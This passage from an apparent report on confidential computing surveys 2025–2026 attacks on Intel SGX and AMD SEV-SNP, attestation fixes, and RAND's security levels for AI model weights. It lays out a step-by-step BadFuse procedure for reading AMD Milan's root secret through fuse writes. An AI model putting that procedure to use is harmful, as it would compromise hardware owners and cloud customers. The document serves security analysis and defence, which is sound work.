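Two other attacks from 2025 targeted SGX on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap, from much of the same team, also built a dictionary of ciphertexts by watching the bus. Battering RAM instead interferes with the traffic. Intel explains that the attack's interposer makes two addresses lead to the same memory, which lets the attacker read and write protected data.

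The difference affects which defenses work. Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have an optional mode that checks whether anyone has altered memory, and Intel says this gives additional protection against Battering RAM's method. These checks don't help against an attacker who only observes memory traffic. AMD's firmware tests for duplicate memory addresses when the machine starts, but Battering RAM can activate them afterwards.

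### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel acknowledges in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack works on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, and repeats that its protections don't cover such physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its protections don't cover them either.

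Both companies had published the limits of their designs before the attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the new attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical access, because each requires possession of the running machine. A stranger also can't walk into a large cloud company's data centre and open a server. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, accepts that as a meaningful protection, but estimates that the attack takes 15 minutes and concludes that even brief access through an insider would be enough.

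The makers' reply is much weaker when the operator is the adversary, because the operator controls the site's physical security. Chuang and colleagues observe that many applications use this hardware precisely to avoid relying on the operator, who owns the machine and can open it at any time.

The reply also doesn't account for attackers who never touch the victim's machine. An ordinary attestation check establishes that a report comes from a genuine chip, but not where that chip is. An attacker can therefore buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key to impersonate a machine in a guarded data centre.

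Rezabek et al. (2026) take a middle position, trusting the cloud company to protect the hardware physically but not with anything its software could read. They note that contracts and the courts usually back up trust in the physical protection. This arrangement is reasonable for the doctor's letter at a large cloud company, because it excludes the many employees with administrator accounts and leaves only the few who can reach the machines. In a hospital's own server room, the same three people may have both kinds of access, so the model's owner gains far less.

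### Proving whose machine it is

Fixing the encryption itself requires new hardware. Intel told the TEE.fail team that a microcode update can't change how its processors encrypt memory. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because the encryption changed with every write, but Intel dropped this feature when it extended protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

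Most work in 2026 has therefore gone into checking where a machine is, or at least who manages it. Every processor has a unique identification number, and its maker's certificates tie its signing key to that number. A cloud company can publish a signed list of its own processors' numbers. The customer checks the report as usual, then looks for the processor's number on the list. An attacker who forges a report with a key extracted from a server at home fails this test, because the key is tied to that server's processor, whose number isn't on the list.

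Intel supports a version of this, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors only. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposed a standard format for the endorsements in July, and Intel has released a first tool that collects the identification numbers. AMD can issue cloud companies their own signing keys, but apparently only if they register with AMD.

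Sakurai's TEE Anchor works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and any organisation can issue the certificates. On an Intel machine, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Another approach ties the report to a separate security chip on the host, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds a component that may have flaws. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry in which several organisations confirm a machine's location, sometimes by sending a witness, and vote on each addition. This is slower but doesn't require trusting a single company.

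All of these return some trust to whoever manages the machine. Sakurai's design explicitly does not cover attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers. It would stop a stranger from posing as Google, but a hospital that wants to steal a model can truthfully certify that it owns the server it is attacking, so the model's owner would need someone other than the hospital to guard the hardware.

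Apple's ledger of Google's hardware serves the same purpose as these lists. Apple also requires proof from two manufacturers, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to pass attestation.

Progress against borrowed GPU reports has been less visible. Intel (2026) now offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100 and B200, in one procedure. This stops the borrowing only if the procedure also proves that the GPU is connected to that virtual machine.

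### A software attack on AMD's root secret

In May 2026 Shen and Qin published an attack that chip makers can't exclude as a physical attack. It extracts the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs only administrator rights on the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. The operator has both, and AMD's design assumes that a hostile operator would have them.

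The first stage, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the security processor. Milan's firmware could be encrypted, and AMD's signature covered the encrypted form, so an attacker can change the decrypted code by supplying a different decryption key, and the signature stays valid. Almost every key produces nonsense. The researchers searched for one that turned the first 4 bytes into a chosen instruction, which takes about 2<sup>32</sup> attempts, or a few minutes. Controlling a second instruction would take 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, which is far too many, but one is enough if it jumps to code that the attacker has already placed in memory. The attacker can place code there because the security processor copies a faulty firmware file into memory, rejects it and doesn't erase it.

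AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021 and raised the firmware's version number. An attacker can still load the old firmware but receives only the old version's secret, so a verifier can detect the deception from the reports. This defence worked until the second stage of the attack, BadFuse.

The security processor blocks software from reading the fuses that hold the root secret, but Shen and Qin found that it doesn't block writing. Writing can turn a 0 into a 1 and has no effect on a bit that is already 1. This is enough to read the secret:

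1. Note the signing secret that the chip currently derives.
2. Write a 1 to the first bit of the root secret and restart the machine.
3. Check the derived secret again. If it has changed, the bit was 0. If it hasn't, the bit was already 1.
4. Repeat for the other 255 bits.

If each restart takes five minutes, the whole procedure lasts about 21 hours. By the end, every bit of the secret on the chip is 1, and the attacker has the only record of the original. In a second, quicker method, the attacker burns the fingerprint of their own public key into other fuses, after which the chip accepts firmware that they have signed. They label this firmware version 255, and the chip releases the root secret.

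With that secret, the attacker can sign reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. AMD replied in April that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That answer is unconvincing because AMD introduced version-dependent keys to prevent a flaw in old firmware from compromising newer versions, and BadFuse shows that they fail to do so on Milan. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and later generations also check the decrypted firmware, which stops the first stage. A customer can avoid the problem by refusing reports from Milan processors.

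Other recent software attacks on SEV-SNP include Fabricked, which manipulates how the chip routes data during start-up, and StackWarp, which can corrupt data or redirect a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD has responded to such attacks with updates that raise the version number, but these help only customers whose attestation checks require the new version.

### RAND's security levels for model weights

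*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of protection against theft. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities and are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels, where it is available, and sets three conditions:

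- The protected area must include defences against physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the protected area and stay there.
- The code inside must be fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the audit must establish that it doesn't leak the weights.

Intel and AMD themselves say that their server processors don't meet the first condition. A laboratory that aims for SL4 with this hardware has to provide the physical protection itself, with guarded buildings, control over who opens a server, and a record of which chips belong there. Renting machines from a small GPU company probably wouldn't provide that protection.

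The second condition effectively rules out a cloud company's ordinary key service and requires the third arrangement described earlier, a key server in a protected area. The weights are still exposed before they reach the inference service if training takes place on ordinary machines, because an unencrypted copy exists there and is the obvious target for a thief. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying that copy as soon as the encrypted version is ready or training in a protected area from the start, so that even the model's owner never has direct access to the weights. Asad and Grunseid found that training in a protected area is slower.

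For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights, including the confidential-computing hardware. BadFuse is the kind of flaw such a team would look for. Shen and Qin had to find it by reverse engineering, because AMD publishes no documentation on how the chip protects its root secret.
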